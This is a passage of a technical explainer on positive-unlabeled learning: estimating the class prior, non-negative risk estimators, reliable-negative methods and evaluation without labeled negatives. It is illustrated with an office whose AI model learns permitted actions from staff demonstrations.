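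In the example, the first round might add "not before 9:00", which leaves pool cases from 9:00 to 21:00. "Not after 17:00" covers only two thirds of those, so the second round adds it. The combined rule permits 9:00 to 17:00, which is correct at both offices. Blocking evening meetings does no harm at the first office, because nobody there asks for one.

The number of rounds is (1/(σε))^q, which is 40 for ε = 0.05, σ = ½ and q = 1. Each round removes at most as many pool cases as the one before, and no case is removed twice, so the last round removes at most 1/40 of the original pool. The true rule was also a candidate in the last round, and would have removed no more cases than the chosen rule did. Forbidden cases that the final rule still accepts therefore make up at most 2.5% of the pool and, by the coverage assumption, at most 5% of real use.

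False rejections add up over the rounds, so each round must produce very few. This makes the sample bound grow as d/(σε)^(2q), ignoring logarithms. With these numbers that is 1,600d, compared with 20d for a perfect pool. Lee and colleagues also give an algorithm with a bounded running time for classes that polynomials approximate well, but the time typically grows exponentially in 1/ε.

Extra cases in the pool thus increase the amount of data needed, but missing cases undermine the guarantee. If the borrowed log dates from before assistants could make payments, it contains no payments. A hypothesis that permits every payment then covers exactly as much of the pool as an otherwise identical one that permits only demonstrated payments, so no number of rounds will distinguish them.

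## Estimating the share of positives in unlabeled data

To turn label scores into yes-or-no decisions, an office usually needs either the label frequency c or the class prior π. Counting the labels gives only their product, and knowing the features of every action in the pool is generally not enough to determine either one.

### Two offices with the same data

Suppose two offices each have a pool of 1,000 candidate actions, and the only recorded feature is the kind of action. Staff at each office have demonstrated 150 permitted actions picked at random from the pool.

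| Kind of action | In the pool | Demonstrated | Permitted at the first office | Permitted at the second office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 400 | 75 | 300 | 150 |
| Email | 300 | 45 | 180 | 90 |
| File | 300 | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 600 | 300 |

Staff at the first office demonstrated a quarter of the actions it permits, and staff at the second demonstrated half. SCAR holds at both, and the columns an outsider could see are identical, but the best rules differ. The first office permits most calendar and email actions, so a rule should accept those two kinds. The second permits fewer than half of the actions of each kind, so the rule with the fewest errors forbids everything.

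The same trick works for any data. Write P, N and U for the distributions of positives, negatives and unlabeled cases, so that U = πP + (1 − π)N. Now reclassify a slice δ of the positives as negatives. The same pool is also

U = (π − δ)P + (1 − π + δ)N′, where N′ = [(1 − π)N + δP] / (1 − π + δ).

N′ is a valid distribution, and there are no labeled negatives to rule it out. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) credits this observation to Blanchard et al. (2010).

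The data do set an upper limit, though. Half the demonstrations are calendar actions, so under SCAR about half of all permitted actions are calendar actions. The pool has only 400 calendar actions, so the office permits at most about 800 actions in total.

### The ratio bound

That reasoning applies to any set S of cases. Dividing the share of the pool that falls in S by the share of positives that does gives

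U(S)/P(S) = π + (1 − π) × N(S)/P(S).

The last term is never negative, so every such ratio is at least π. In the table, the ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 for calendar actions, 1 for email and 1.5 for files. The smallest ratio over all sets is the largest value of π that fits the data. According to Zhu and colleagues, almost all existing methods return an estimate of this largest value, and so they need an assumption under which it is also the true one. The survey by Bekker and Davis ranks the usual assumptions from strongest to weakest:

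1. **Separable classes.** No permitted action has the same features as a forbidden one.
2. **A purely positive region.** Some recognizable group of actions, such as internal room bookings, contains permitted actions and no forbidden ones. Elsewhere the classes may overlap. (In the strict version, a few feature values define the group, while a looser version allows any function of the features.)
3. **Irreducibility.** The negative distribution is not a mixture containing the positive distribution. Equivalently, N(S)/P(S) gets as close to zero as one likes for some choice of S, even if it never reaches zero.

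Irreducibility can hold even when negatives occur everywhere. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives an example with two normal distributions that have different means, where the positives vary at least as much as the negatives. Suppose the positives center on 0, the negatives center on 2, both have variance 1, and π is 0.6. The region below −1 contains 16% of the positives and 0.13% of the negatives, so its share of the unlabeled data divided by its share of the positives is 0.603. Regions further left bring this ratio closer to 0.6. If the negatives have variance 4 instead, their density falls more slowly than the positives' in both directions. No set then has a ratio below about 0.70, so an estimate of π based on the lowest ratio stays too high even with more data.

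Irreducibility alone also does not limit how much data an estimate needs. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, because the nearly pure sets may contain hardly any positives. A purely positive region of reasonable size avoids this problem.

### Averages, trees and kernels

Elkan and Noto's estimator starts with a classifier that predicts the probability that a case is labeled. It averages the classifier's scores over held-out labeled positives and uses the result as c. If the classes are separable, every positive has a score of exactly c, so the average is correct. If they overlap, positives that resemble negatives have lower scores, which lowers the average and raises the estimate of π. With the table's data, the scores are 0.1875 for calendar actions, 0.15 for email and 0.10 for files. Their average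 over the demonstrations is 0.159, which gives π = 0.15/0.159, or about 0.94, above the maximum possible for this pool, 0.8.

Taking the highest score instead of the average gives 0.8, but the estimate then depends on whichever single case the classifier overrates most. *Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) introduces TIcE, a method that instead uses a decision tree to find the group of cases with the highest labeled share. That share is a lower bound on c. If a quarter of the actions in a group are labeled, c is a quarter if every action in the group is permitted, and higher if some are not.

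Suppose the first office also records whether a calendar action involves outside guests. Staff demonstrated 50 of the 200 internal bookings and 25 of the 200 bookings with guests. The tree starts from the whole pool, which has a labeled share of 0.15. Splitting by kind of action gives a share of 0.1875 for calendar actions, and splitting those by guests gives 0.25 for internal bookings. The estimate of π falls to 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, which is correct if the office permits every internal booking. The data would also fit an office that permits only half of the internal bookings and 300 actions overall.

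Kernel embedding approaches the same limit from the other side. For any guess at π, one can solve for the negative distribution:

N = (U − πP)/(1 − π).

If the guess is 0.9, the share of forbidden actions that are calendar actions would be (0.40 − 0.45)/0.1, or −50%, so the guess is too high. At 0.8 the share is zero, the lowest possible value. Continuous features can't be checked one value at a time, so Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, represent each sample by its average position in a kernel's feature space. For each guess, they compute the position of the reconstructed negatives and measure its distance from the nearest weighted average of the observed cases. The distance stays near zero for guesses up to the true π and then climbs, so the estimate is the guess at which the distance, or its slope, passes a threshold.

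Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that estimating a probability for every case is a roundabout way to find a single number, the share of positives, and their method avoids doing so. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size if some smooth function is near its minimum on negatives and clearly higher on positives. The method is slow, however, and Bekker and Davis report that KM2, the version used in later comparisons, was feasible only on small subsets of their data.

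A learner that can request labels can construct a region containing only positives. Mansouri and colleagues first narrow down the hypotheses, then request a label for every case that all the remaining hypotheses accept. The fraction confirmed is their estimate of c. This works only if some hypothesis in the class is correct.

### Choosing the best band

A classifier that separates demonstrations from the pool reduces each action to a single score, which makes the search for a pure region one-dimensional. Lin (2018), in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, used this reduction to borrow estimators from statistics, where the corresponding problem is estimating how many of a large set of hypotheses are true. Best-bin estimation, the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, applies the ratio bound to the scores directly:

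1. Train the classifier on part of the demonstrations and part of the pool.
2. Score the held-out demonstrations and the held-out pool cases.
3. For each cutoff, divide the share of pool cases above it by the share of demonstrations above it.
4. Add a margin for sampling error to each ratio, find the cutoff with the lowest total, and return the plain ratio there.

Suppose an office collected its demonstrations separately from its pool, and π is 0.6. The top band of scores holds 40% of the held-out demonstrations and 24% of the pool, so the ratio is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. A wider band holds 90% of the held-out demonstrations and 60% of the pool, so the ratio is about 0.67. The smaller ratio is the better estimate because the wider band also includes 15% of the pool's forbidden actions, by the ratio formula.

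The smallest ratio of all may be a fluke, however. A band with two demonstrations and no pool cases has a ratio of zero. The margin in step 4 rules out such bands. Apart from a factor slightly above 1, it is

(1/q) × [√(ln(4/δ)/(2n₁)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n₂))],

where q is the share of held-out demonstrations in the band, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of held-out pool cases and demonstrations, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 10,000 of each and δ = 0.1, the totals are 0.668 for the top band and 0.697 for the wider one, so the method chooses the top band and returns 0.6. With 1,000 pool cases and 150 demonstrations, the totals are 0.98 and 0.84. The method then chooses the wider band and returns 0.67, because 40% of 150 demonstrations is too few to trust.

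Garg and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to π if some cutoff has positives but no negatives above it. Unlike the Elkan–Noto average, this method doesn't require the classifier's scores to be calibrated probabilities, but it does require the pool to be a fair sample. If the office used only the actions left after removing its demonstrations, the same bands would estimate the share of positives in that remainder, which Wang and colleagues showed is smaller than π. Putting the demonstrations back fixes this.

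### How large the errors are

Garg and colleagues compared estimators on images and film reviews, using unlabeled data in which half the examples were positive. The table shows how far each estimator's results were, on average, from the true share of 0.5.

| Task | Elkan–Noto | KM2 | TIcE | Best-bin | Best-bin with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0.251 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
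| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | 0.226 | 0.331 | 0.286 | 0.176 | 0.078 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.120 | – | – | 0.011 | 0.008 |

The CIFAR-10 figures for methods that use a classifier come from a ResNet, a standard image network. The method in the last column alternates between estimating π and training the classifier. Before each further round, it drops the estimated fraction π of the pool, choosing the cases that look most positive. Without this step, a large network eventually memorizes the pool's positives as negatives, and its top band becomes less pure.

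The comparison makes Elkan–Noto and plain best-bin look better than they would in practice. Their classifiers, unlike the retrained version, stopped training at the point where they were most accurate on fully labeled data, which someone with only positive and unlabeled data couldn't identify. An earlier score-based method, DEDPUL, did about as well as plain best-bin, so most of the gain on photographs seems to come from the retraining and from using a neural network's scores at all.

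The ranking changes on other data. KM2 and TIcE gave the most accurate estimates in the earlier tests that Bekker and Davis describe, which used a small benchmark of 11 datasets. Bekker and Davis warn that such comparisons mostly use artificial data under idealized conditions, and they consider the best method in practice an open question. Best-bin estimation is still in use, for example in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026). *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) assumes that π is known and uses older estimators when it isn't.

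An office can instead have someone judge a random sample of the pool. With 100 actions and a true share of 0.5, the estimate would be off by about 0.04 on average. That is a smaller error than any method in the table achieves on dogs against cats, and sampling requires no assumption about pure regions. It also produces some confirmed negatives.

### When no action is certain to be permitted

The ratio bound fails in a predictable way when even the safest-looking cases include some negatives. Zhu and colleagues show that

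smallest ratio = π / (highest probability that any case is positive).

At the first office, calendar actions are the most likely to be permitted, at 75%, and 0.6/0.75 gives the 0.8 found earlier. At the second office, they are permitted 37.5% of the time, and 0.3/0.375 is also 0.8. An estimator that relies on irreducibility therefore treats the kind of action most likely to be permitted as certain to be permitted, regardless of its true probability. With π set to 0.8, c is 0.1875, and dividing the scores by c gives probabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.53, so the office would permit all three kinds. The estimator is biased toward false acceptances, which is the wrong direction for an agent to err.

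Zhu and colleagues give three practical cases where this happens. In nuclear detection, background radiation covers every energy at which the source of interest emits. In marketing, no customer's recorded features make a purchase certain. In health surveys, some people with a stigmatized condition don't report it, so no set of features guarantees a report. Permissions seem likely to have the same problem whenever the record omits something that matters, such as who is allowed to see a file.

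Their remedy needs outside knowledge about part of the data. Suppose a manager reviews calendar actions at the first office and finds that 75% are permissible. Multiplying the calendar ratio by that figure gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. To use this with any existing estimator, the method randomly discards some of the pool:

1. Keep each calendar action with probability 0.75, and keep everything else. About 900 of the 1,000 actions remain, 300 of them calendar actions.
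2. Run the estimator on what remains. The smallest ratio is now (300/900)/0.50, or 0.667.
3. Multiply by the share of the pool kept: 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.6.

If the manager can say only that at most 90% of calendar actions are permissible, the estimate is 0.72, which is still better than 0.8. In general, a loose upper limit never makes the bias worse.

Zhu and colleagues tested this correction with four estimators on ten datasets that violate irreducibility, and it reduced the average error in 38 of the 40 combinations. On simulated gamma-ray spectra, TIcE's error fell from 0.095 to 0.019 and a kernel method's fell from 0.163 to 0.042. An earlier correction, from *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020), moves the pool cases that look most positive into the positive sample. It requires no outside knowledge, but Zhu and colleagues proved that an idealized form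 of its practical algorithm underestimates the share of positives when irreducibility holds.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with the assumption that two features are independent within one class. For example, this would hold if the assistant's forbidden emails were equally likely to be sent after hours whether or not they had an outside recipient.

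| Outside recipient | After hours | Emails in the pool | Share of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 124 | 4% |
| Yes | No | 196 | 16% |
| No | Yes | 196 | 16% |
| No | No | 484 | 64% |

The smallest ratio is 0.484/0.64, so the ratio bound gives 0.76. If we guess that the office permits 300 of the 1,000 emails and subtract them in the proportions of the demonstrations, 43% of the remaining emails with outside recipients are after hours, compared with 34% of the internal ones. The features are related, so the guess is wrong. A guess of 700 is also wrong, because the percentages become 53% and 70% and the features are related in the opposite direction. A guess of 600 leaves exactly 100 emails in each row, so the features are independent and π is 0.6.

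The calculation generally requires solving a quadratic equation, and another choice of features may be needed to rule out a second solution. When features can take more than two values, Hirose and colleagues can also test the independence assumption by checking whether any dependence remains after the estimate removes the simple correlation. Irreducibility has no such test because, as Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, it concerns a leftover distribution that nobody observes. They extend the independence approach to the case of several unlabeled pools that mix the same classes in different proportions, with no clean sample of positives.

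Independence may be a poor assumption for prohibitions, though. Offices often forbid combinations, such as sending payroll data to someone outside the company, and such a rule makes the type of data and the recipient strongly related among forbidden actions. An office would have to find two other features that are independent among those actions.

### What a wrong estimate costs

As we saw in the last section, when no hypothesis is perfect, a learner that doesn't know π can guarantee an error only within a factor of about

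max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π)

of the best hypothesis in the class. At π = 0.9 the factor is 9, so if the best hypothesis is wrong on 5% of cases, the guarantee allows an error of 45%.

The learner that achieves this, which comes from *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, minimizes

(share of the pool accepted) + w × (share of demonstrations rejected),

with w = 1. Someone who knows π can set w = 2π, which makes this sum the ordinary error rate plus a constant, and the extra factor disappears. With an estimate π̂ in place of π, the factor is the larger of (2π̂ − π)/π and its reciprocal. If the true value is 0.9, an estimate of 0.95 brings the factor down from 9 to 1.1, and an estimate of 0.8 brings it down to 1.3.

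Using a biased estimate of π can be worse than using none. At the second office, the true π is 0.3, but the ratio bound gives 0.8. Setting w to twice this estimate, 1.6, makes the learner select "permit everything", which is wrong on 70% of actions. With w = 1, permitting only calendar actions ties with permitting both calendar and email actions, and these rules are wrong on 40% and 52% of actions, respectively. Forbidding everything would be wrong on 30%.

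## Training and testing a classifier without negative examples

Finding the hypothesis that covers the fewest unlabeled cases is difficult in practice, so most methods start from ordinary two-class training and compensate for the missing negatives. Bekker and Davis sort these methods into three main families. Two-step methods first pick out unlabeled cases that are very likely negative. Biased learning treats all unlabeled cases as negative and allows for some of them being positive. The third family uses π to correct the training.

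### Picking out reliable negatives

Liu and colleagues used a two-step method based on spies, which are labeled positives hidden among the unlabeled cases. The office could do the same:

1. Hide 15 of the 150 demonstrations among the 850 unmarked actions.
2. Train a classifier to separate the other 135 demonstrations from this enlarged pool, as if everything in the pool were forbidden.
3. Find the lowest score that any spy receives, and take every unmarked action that scores lower as a reliable negative.
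4. Train a second classifier on all 150 demonstrations and the reliable negatives. It can also use the remaining unmarked actions, by repeatedly guessing their classes and retraining.

The pool already contains 450 permitted actions, and the first classifier treats the spies the same way as those actions. The spies' scores therefore show how low a hidden permitted action tends to score. Under SCAR, a hidden permitted action is as likely as any of the 15 spies to have the lowest score of the 16, so on average 1/16 of the 450, or about 28, become reliable negatives by mistake. With only four spies, the average share would be 1/5, or 90 actions. Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, describe the need for enough labeled positives as a common limitation of two-step methods.

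There are many other ways to do the first step. One early method for text lists the words that are more common in the positives than in the pool, and takes documents with none of those words as negatives. The list can be so long that hardly any documents qualify. Other methods take as negatives the cases farthest from their nearest positives, or whole clusters that contain no positives. The second step can also add the pool cases that the classifier rejects to the negatives and train again. One safeguard is to stop when the classifier rejects more than 5% of the labeled positives.

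All of these methods assume that hidden positives resemble the labeled ones and that negatives look different. Bekker and Davis recommend them when there is a clear gap between the classes, because the methods then tolerate departures from SCAR better than the other two families do. If the classes are separable but close together, Bekker and Davis expect methods that rely on SCAR to do better.

An office's permissions probably don't leave a clear gap between permitted and forbidden actions. Emptying a shared folder may look unlike anything staff have demonstrated, so it would become a reliable negative. The email that sends the payroll file to two strangers looks much like a demonstrated email, so it would score about as high as the spies and would not be labeled negative. The second classifier then learns mostly from forbidden actions that were already easy to recognize.

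### Treating the pool as noisy negatives

Biased learning trains on the whole unlabeled pool as if it were negative, without first searching for reliable negatives, but penalizes mistakes on labeled positives more heavily. The biased support vector machine has a separate penalty for each kind of mistake, and the user has to find a good pair by trial. The method that required training 621 support vector machines in Elkan and Noto's comparison works this way. A variant called bagging trains many classifiers, each on the positives and a random part of the pool, and combines them so no single mislabeled action has much influence.

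The weights can also come from a formula. One version of logistic regression weights each labeled positive by the unlabeled share of the data and each unlabeled case by the labeled share, which gives weights of 0.85 and 0.15 for the office. Staff demonstrated 20 of the 100 requests to share a file with a colleague, so the weighted count is 17 for accepting and 12 for rejecting, and the classifier correctly accepts. Staff demonstrated only five of the requests to share with outsiders, so the count is 4.25 for accepting and 14.25 for rejecting, and the classifier correctly rejects.

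But suppose that staff had demonstrated 14 of 100 requests of some other kind. With c = 0.25, about 56 of the 100 are permitted, so the office should accept requests of this kind. The weighted count is 11.9 for accepting and 12.9 for rejecting. These weights amount to a cutoff of cπ, or 0.15, on the chance of being labeled, but the correct cutoff is 0.5c, or 0.125. The two agree only if π is 0.5. Bekker and Davis give weights that work for any π: 1 − c/2 for labeled positives and c/2 for unlabeled cases. Here those weights are 0.875 and 0.125, and the count becomes 12.3 for accepting and 10.8 for rejecting.

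An office that considers a false acceptance ten times as bad as a false rejection can move the cutoff to 0.227, as before, by using weights of 0.773 and 0.227. These weights lead to correct decisions at the chosen cutoff, but the classifier's outputs no longer estimate the probability that an action is permitted.

### Recovering the ordinary loss

The third family includes Elkan and Noto's two methods, one of which corrects a classifier's output while the other reweights the pool. Another approach, now the basis of many PU methods for neural networks, rewrites the quantity that training minimizes so that it can be calculated without negative examples.

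A loss measures how badly a classifier's score fits a class. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and networks train on smoother versions of it. As before, let P, N and U be the distributions of positives, negatives and unlabeled cases. Write L₊ for the average loss when the right answer is "accept", and L₋ for the average loss when it is "reject". With both classes labeled, training minimizes

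R = π L₊(P) + (1 − π) L₋(N).

The office has no sample from N. But if the pool is a fair sample of the population, it is a mixture of positives and negatives, and so

L₋(U) = π L₋(P) + (1 − π) L₋(N).

Solving for the last term and substituting it into the first equation gives

R = π L₊(P) + L₋(U) − π L₋(P).

Every term now involves only positive or unlabeled cases. Treating the whole unlabeled pool as negative wrongly penalizes the classifier for accepting the positives in it, and the last term subtracts that penalty.

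If π = 0.6 and a rule accepts 90% of permitted actions and 40% of forbidden ones, it accepts 0.54 + 0.16 = 70% of the pool. The formula gives an error rate of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.22. Counting the errors directly gives the same total, since 6% of all actions are false rejections and 16% are false acceptances.

Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama introduced this approach in 2014 and gave the general formula in 2015. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that for any fixed classifier its average over many samples equals the true loss. If the two losses for any score add up to 1, as they do for right-or-wrong decisions, the formula simplifies to

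R = 2π L₊(P) + L₋(U) − π.

This replaces the error in Liu and colleagues' formula with a general loss. No such loss is convex, so training can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. The 2015 version avoids this for linear models by using other losses, such as the logistic loss.

Unlabeled data can even be more useful than a small number of confirmed negatives. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a 2016 result for models of limited flexibility. The guarantee for PU learning is better than the guarantee for ordinary learning with the same n₁ positives when

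π/√n₁ + 1/√n₂ < (1 − π)/√n₃,

where n₂ is the number of unlabeled cases and n₃ is the number of labeled negatives that ordinary learning would have. With 150 demonstrations, a separate pool of 1,000 and π = 0.6, this holds when n₃ is at most 24. Even with an unlimited pool, it holds only up to 66. These are comparisons of upper bounds and so only a rough guide, but they suggest that an office that can write down 100 typical forbidden actions may gain more from doing so than from logging more unlabeled ones.

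### Why flexible networks overfit

The part of the formula that stands in for the negatives is

L₋(U) − π L₋(P).

Its true value is (1 − π)L₋(N), which can't be negative, but training a flexible network tends to push the finite-sample estimate below zero.

Suppose a network memorizes the office's data, accepting each of the 150 demonstrations and rejecting every action in a separately collected pool. On the training data, L₊(P) and L₋(U) are then 0 and L₋(P) is 1, so the estimated error is −π, or −60%. The network permits only what staff have demonstrated, so if new actions all differ from the demonstrations, it blocks every permitted one and its true error is 60%. With a loss that has no upper limit, such as the logistic loss, the estimate can keep falling indefinitely as the network becomes more confident about the demonstrations.

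Kiryo and colleagues trained a network to separate even digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. The estimated loss on the training data fell below zero and kept falling. The network's loss on new digits was at first lower than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives, but it ended up higher. A linear model trained on the same data didn't have this problem.

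Their correction replaces the negative part with zero whenever its estimate falls below zero:

R = π L₊(P) + max{0, L₋(U) − π L₋(P)}.

The algorithm trains on small batches of data. If the negative part computed on a batch is above zero, or not too far below it, the algorithm takes an ordinary step to reduce the total. Otherwise, it takes a step that raises the negative part, which partly undoes the overfitting on that batch.

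This reverse step matters because the formula alone doesn't rule out memorization. The network that memorized the office's data would now have an estimated error of 0 instead of −60%, which is still the lowest possible value. The training guarantees proved by Kiryo and colleagues also require a model of limited flexibility. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average, but under mild conditions this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow.

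Kiryo and colleagues tested the correction, called non-negative PU learning, by training deep networks on four datasets with 1,000 labeled positives each. It stopped the overfitting on all four. On three, it also beat ordinary supervised learning with the same positives and a few hundred labeled negatives, and on the fourth the two methods performed about equally.

They also gave the method wrong values of π, from 20% too low to 20% too high. Underestimates did more harm than overestimates, and on CIFAR-10 the highest value gave the best result. They attribute this to the correction, which applies more often when π is larger and so limits overfitting more. This doesn't give an office a reason to guess high, because the tests counted false acceptances and false rejections equally, and a larger π puts more weight on avoiding false rejections, which favors permitting more.

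### What newer designs add

Distribution matching uses π as a target. Dist-PU, a method from 2022, trains a network so that its average prediction is close to 1 on labeled positives and close to π on the pool. If π is 0.6, a network could meet the second condition by giving every pool case a score of 0.6, so the method also penalizes predictions that are far from both 0 and 1.

Zavitsanos and Paliouras keep the non-negative formula but use a loss that gives less weight to cases the classifier already gets right. This helps when positives are rare and some closely resemble negatives.

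Other designs focus on the representation, the list of numbers a network computes for each case before classifying it. *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduced NcPU, which pulls together the representations of images that seem to belong to the same class. The classes of unlabeled images are guesses, so some pairs contain images from different classes. These wrong pairs have the most influence on the usual loss because their representations start far apart. NcPU takes the square root of that loss, which gives more influence to pairs that are already close.

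NcPU then updates the estimated label of each unlabeled image toward the class whose average representation is closer. Without a source of negatives, this process tends toward accepting every image. On CIFAR-100 it accepted 99% of the positives, but a third of the images it accepted were negative. NcPU therefore labels an image negative whenever the classifier confidently rejects it, and later updates can reverse that label.

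With 1,000 labeled positives and no estimate of π, NcPU classified 97.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 97.0% for a standard network trained on full labels. On CIFAR-100, NcPU was 1.4 percentage points behind. However, the fully labeled network was trained without the new loss. Adding it widened the gap on CIFAR-100 to 6.3 points, which is a better measure of how much accuracy is lost when labels are missing.

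The same loss raised the accuracy of plain unbiased PU learning on CIFAR-10 from 69% to 97%, given the true π. Non-negative PU learning with this loss also reached 97%, so its correction was no longer needed on CIFAR-10, although it still helped on CIFAR-100. As with one-class detectors, better features improved accuracy more than a better formula did. This approach may be hard to apply to agents, because NcPU trains on randomly altered copies of each image. A cropped picture of a dog usually still shows a dog, but changing one recipient of an email can make a permitted action forbidden.

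In *Angular Regularization for Positive-Unlabeled Learning on the Hypersphere*, Sevetlidis, Pavlidis and Gasteratos (2025) place representations on a sphere. Training pulls the labeled positives toward a single direction and spreads out the unlabeled cases. The classifier then accepts any case close enough to that direction. The method doesn't require π. The paper describes setting the cutoff for "close enough" by maximizing F1 on a validation set, which normally requires known negatives, but it later describes a calibration that uses only unlabeled scores.

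In-context learning requires no training on the office's data. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* describes PUICL, a small transformer trained once on about 4.8 million synthetic datasets, each generated by a random neural network. PUICL takes a new set of labeled positives and unlabeled cases as input and returns a probability for each unlabeled case in one pass. On 20 tasks built from real tabular data, its average AUROC was 0.882, compared with 0.841 for the best of four other methods. Its average accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 78.6% for the runner-up, and its F1 was nearly equal to the best.

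PUICL inherits the SCAR assumption from its synthetic training data. Its training datasets had at most 20 features, 100 to 300 labeled positives, and unlabeled pools in which 10% to 90% of the cases were negative (a share the paper calls π). Those pools were at most twice as large as the labeled set, whereas the office has 850 unmarked actions and 150 demonstrations. The model doesn't output an estimate of the class prior, so it is hard to check its cutoff or adjust it when one kind of error is worse than the other.

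### Measuring success without negatives

Once the office has trained several classifiers, it has to choose one. Two common measures are recall, which is one minus the false rejection rate, and precision, the share of accepted cases that are positive. Under SCAR, held-out demonstrations give an estimate of recall. Precision is

π × recall / P(accept),

so it depends on π. A rule that accepts 90% of the demonstrations and 70% of all actions has a precision of 77% if π is 0.6, and 90% if π is 0.7.

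Without π, the office can still compare rules by the criterion

recall² / P(accept).

This equals precision times recall, divided by π. Since π is the same for every rule, the rule with the highest value also has the highest product of precision and recall. "Permit everything" gets a value of 1, and the rule above gets 0.81/0.7, or about 1.16. Many biased-learning methods choose their penalties this way.

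Wang and colleagues recommend two other measures for choosing between classifiers. Proxy accuracy is

2π × (share of held-out positives accepted) + (share of the pool rejected).

For the same rule, with π = 0.6, the proxy accuracy is 1.08 + 0.3 = 1.38. Subtracting π gives 0.78, the rule's true accuracy. Since π is the same for every classifier, the one with the highest proxy accuracy is also the most accurate, given enough held-out data and the right π.

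Proxy AUC is the chance that a random held-out positive scores higher than a random unlabeled case, with ties counting half. It can be computed without knowing π. Some of the unlabeled cases are positives, and a labeled positive scores higher than those only half the time. In the two-sample setting, where a share π of the unlabeled cases are positive, the proxy is therefore π/2 + (1 − π) × true AUC. With π = 0.6, even a perfect classifier gets only 0.7. The proxy still orders classifiers correctly by true AUC, but it measures only how well each one ranks cases, not how well its cutoff is set.

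Small samples limit all of these measures. With 30 held-out demonstrations and a recall of 90%, the standard error of the recall estimate is about 5.5 percentage points. Estimating accuracy multiplies this error by 2π, where π is the proportion of positives. At π = 0.6, the result is about 6.6 points of accuracy, more than the difference between many competing methods.

### A benchmark of seventeen algorithms

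According to Wang and colleagues, researchers in many PU papers used a validation set with both classes labeled to choose settings or decide when to stop training. This contradicts the premise of PU learning, and anyone who had labeled negatives could train on them. Wang and colleagues say that even another recent benchmark, PU-Bench, assumes that true labels are available for validation.

Their own benchmark compares 17 algorithms on two sets of photographs, one set of handwritten digits and one table of measurements of printed letters. They labeled 30% of the positives in each dataset. For every algorithm, they tried ten random combinations of settings and picked the best one separately by proxy accuracy, proxy AUC and accuracy on the true labels. The table shows how the choice of measure affected accuracy on new images for four algorithms on one version of CIFAR-10, where half the images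 are positive.

| Algorithm | Chosen by proxy accuracy | Chosen by proxy AUC | Chosen by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative PU | 82.0% | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| VPU | 84.9% | 65.7% | 85.8% |
| P³Mix-E | 72.7% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Holistic-PU | 50.2% | 50.0% | 81.8% |

For the first three, selecting by proxy accuracy worked nearly as well as selecting by the true labels. Proxy AUC is a poor guide to accuracy because it ignores the cutoff. The version of P³Mix-E it selected had a true AUC of 0.926 but accepted every image. Holistic-PU, which classifies examples by how their predictions change during training, seems to depend on labeled negatives for its settings. With settings chosen by proxy accuracy, it accepted 99.5% of the positives and nearly all the negatives. A test that tuned on true labels would have shown only the 81.8% result.

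No algorithm did best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple ones did about as well as later ones. NcPU and PUICL weren't among the 17, so the benchmark doesn't show whether they would have done better. Wang and colleagues also note that their datasets are fairly small.

### Correcting for a leftover pool

The early methods in the benchmark did well only after a correction. The formula of du Plessis and colleagues applies to the two-sample setting, but the office's data is one-sample, so 53% of the 850 leftover actions are permitted, not 60%.

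A perfect rule accepts all 450 permitted actions in the leftover pool and none of the 400 forbidden ones. The negative part of the formula should then be zero, but it comes out as 0.53 − 0.60 = −0.07. The non-negative method treats this as overfitting and moves the rule away from the right answer. To bring the negative part back to zero while still accepting every permitted action, the rule would have to accept 510 of the 850 actions (60%), and 60 of those would be forbidden. Wang and colleagues found that uncorrected methods consistently lost accuracy as the number of labeled positives grew.

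The office can correct this by putting the labeled positives back into the pool when it calculates L₋(U). It then averages over all 1,000 actions, 60% of which are permitted, so the formula is unbiased again. The same demonstrations still serve as the labeled positives in the other two terms.

Wang and colleagues tested the correction on two versions of CIFAR-10. In Case 1, the positives are airplanes, cars, birds, ships and trucks. In Case 2, they are birds, cats, dogs, horses and trucks. The table gives results without and with the correction, for settings chosen by proxy accuracy. The false acceptance rates are calculated from the reported accuracy and recall, given that half the test images are positive.

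| Algorithm | Accuracy, Case 1 | False acceptance rate, Case 1 | Accuracy, Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased PU | 80.2% → 85.9% | 24% → 15% | 66.2% → 77.2% |
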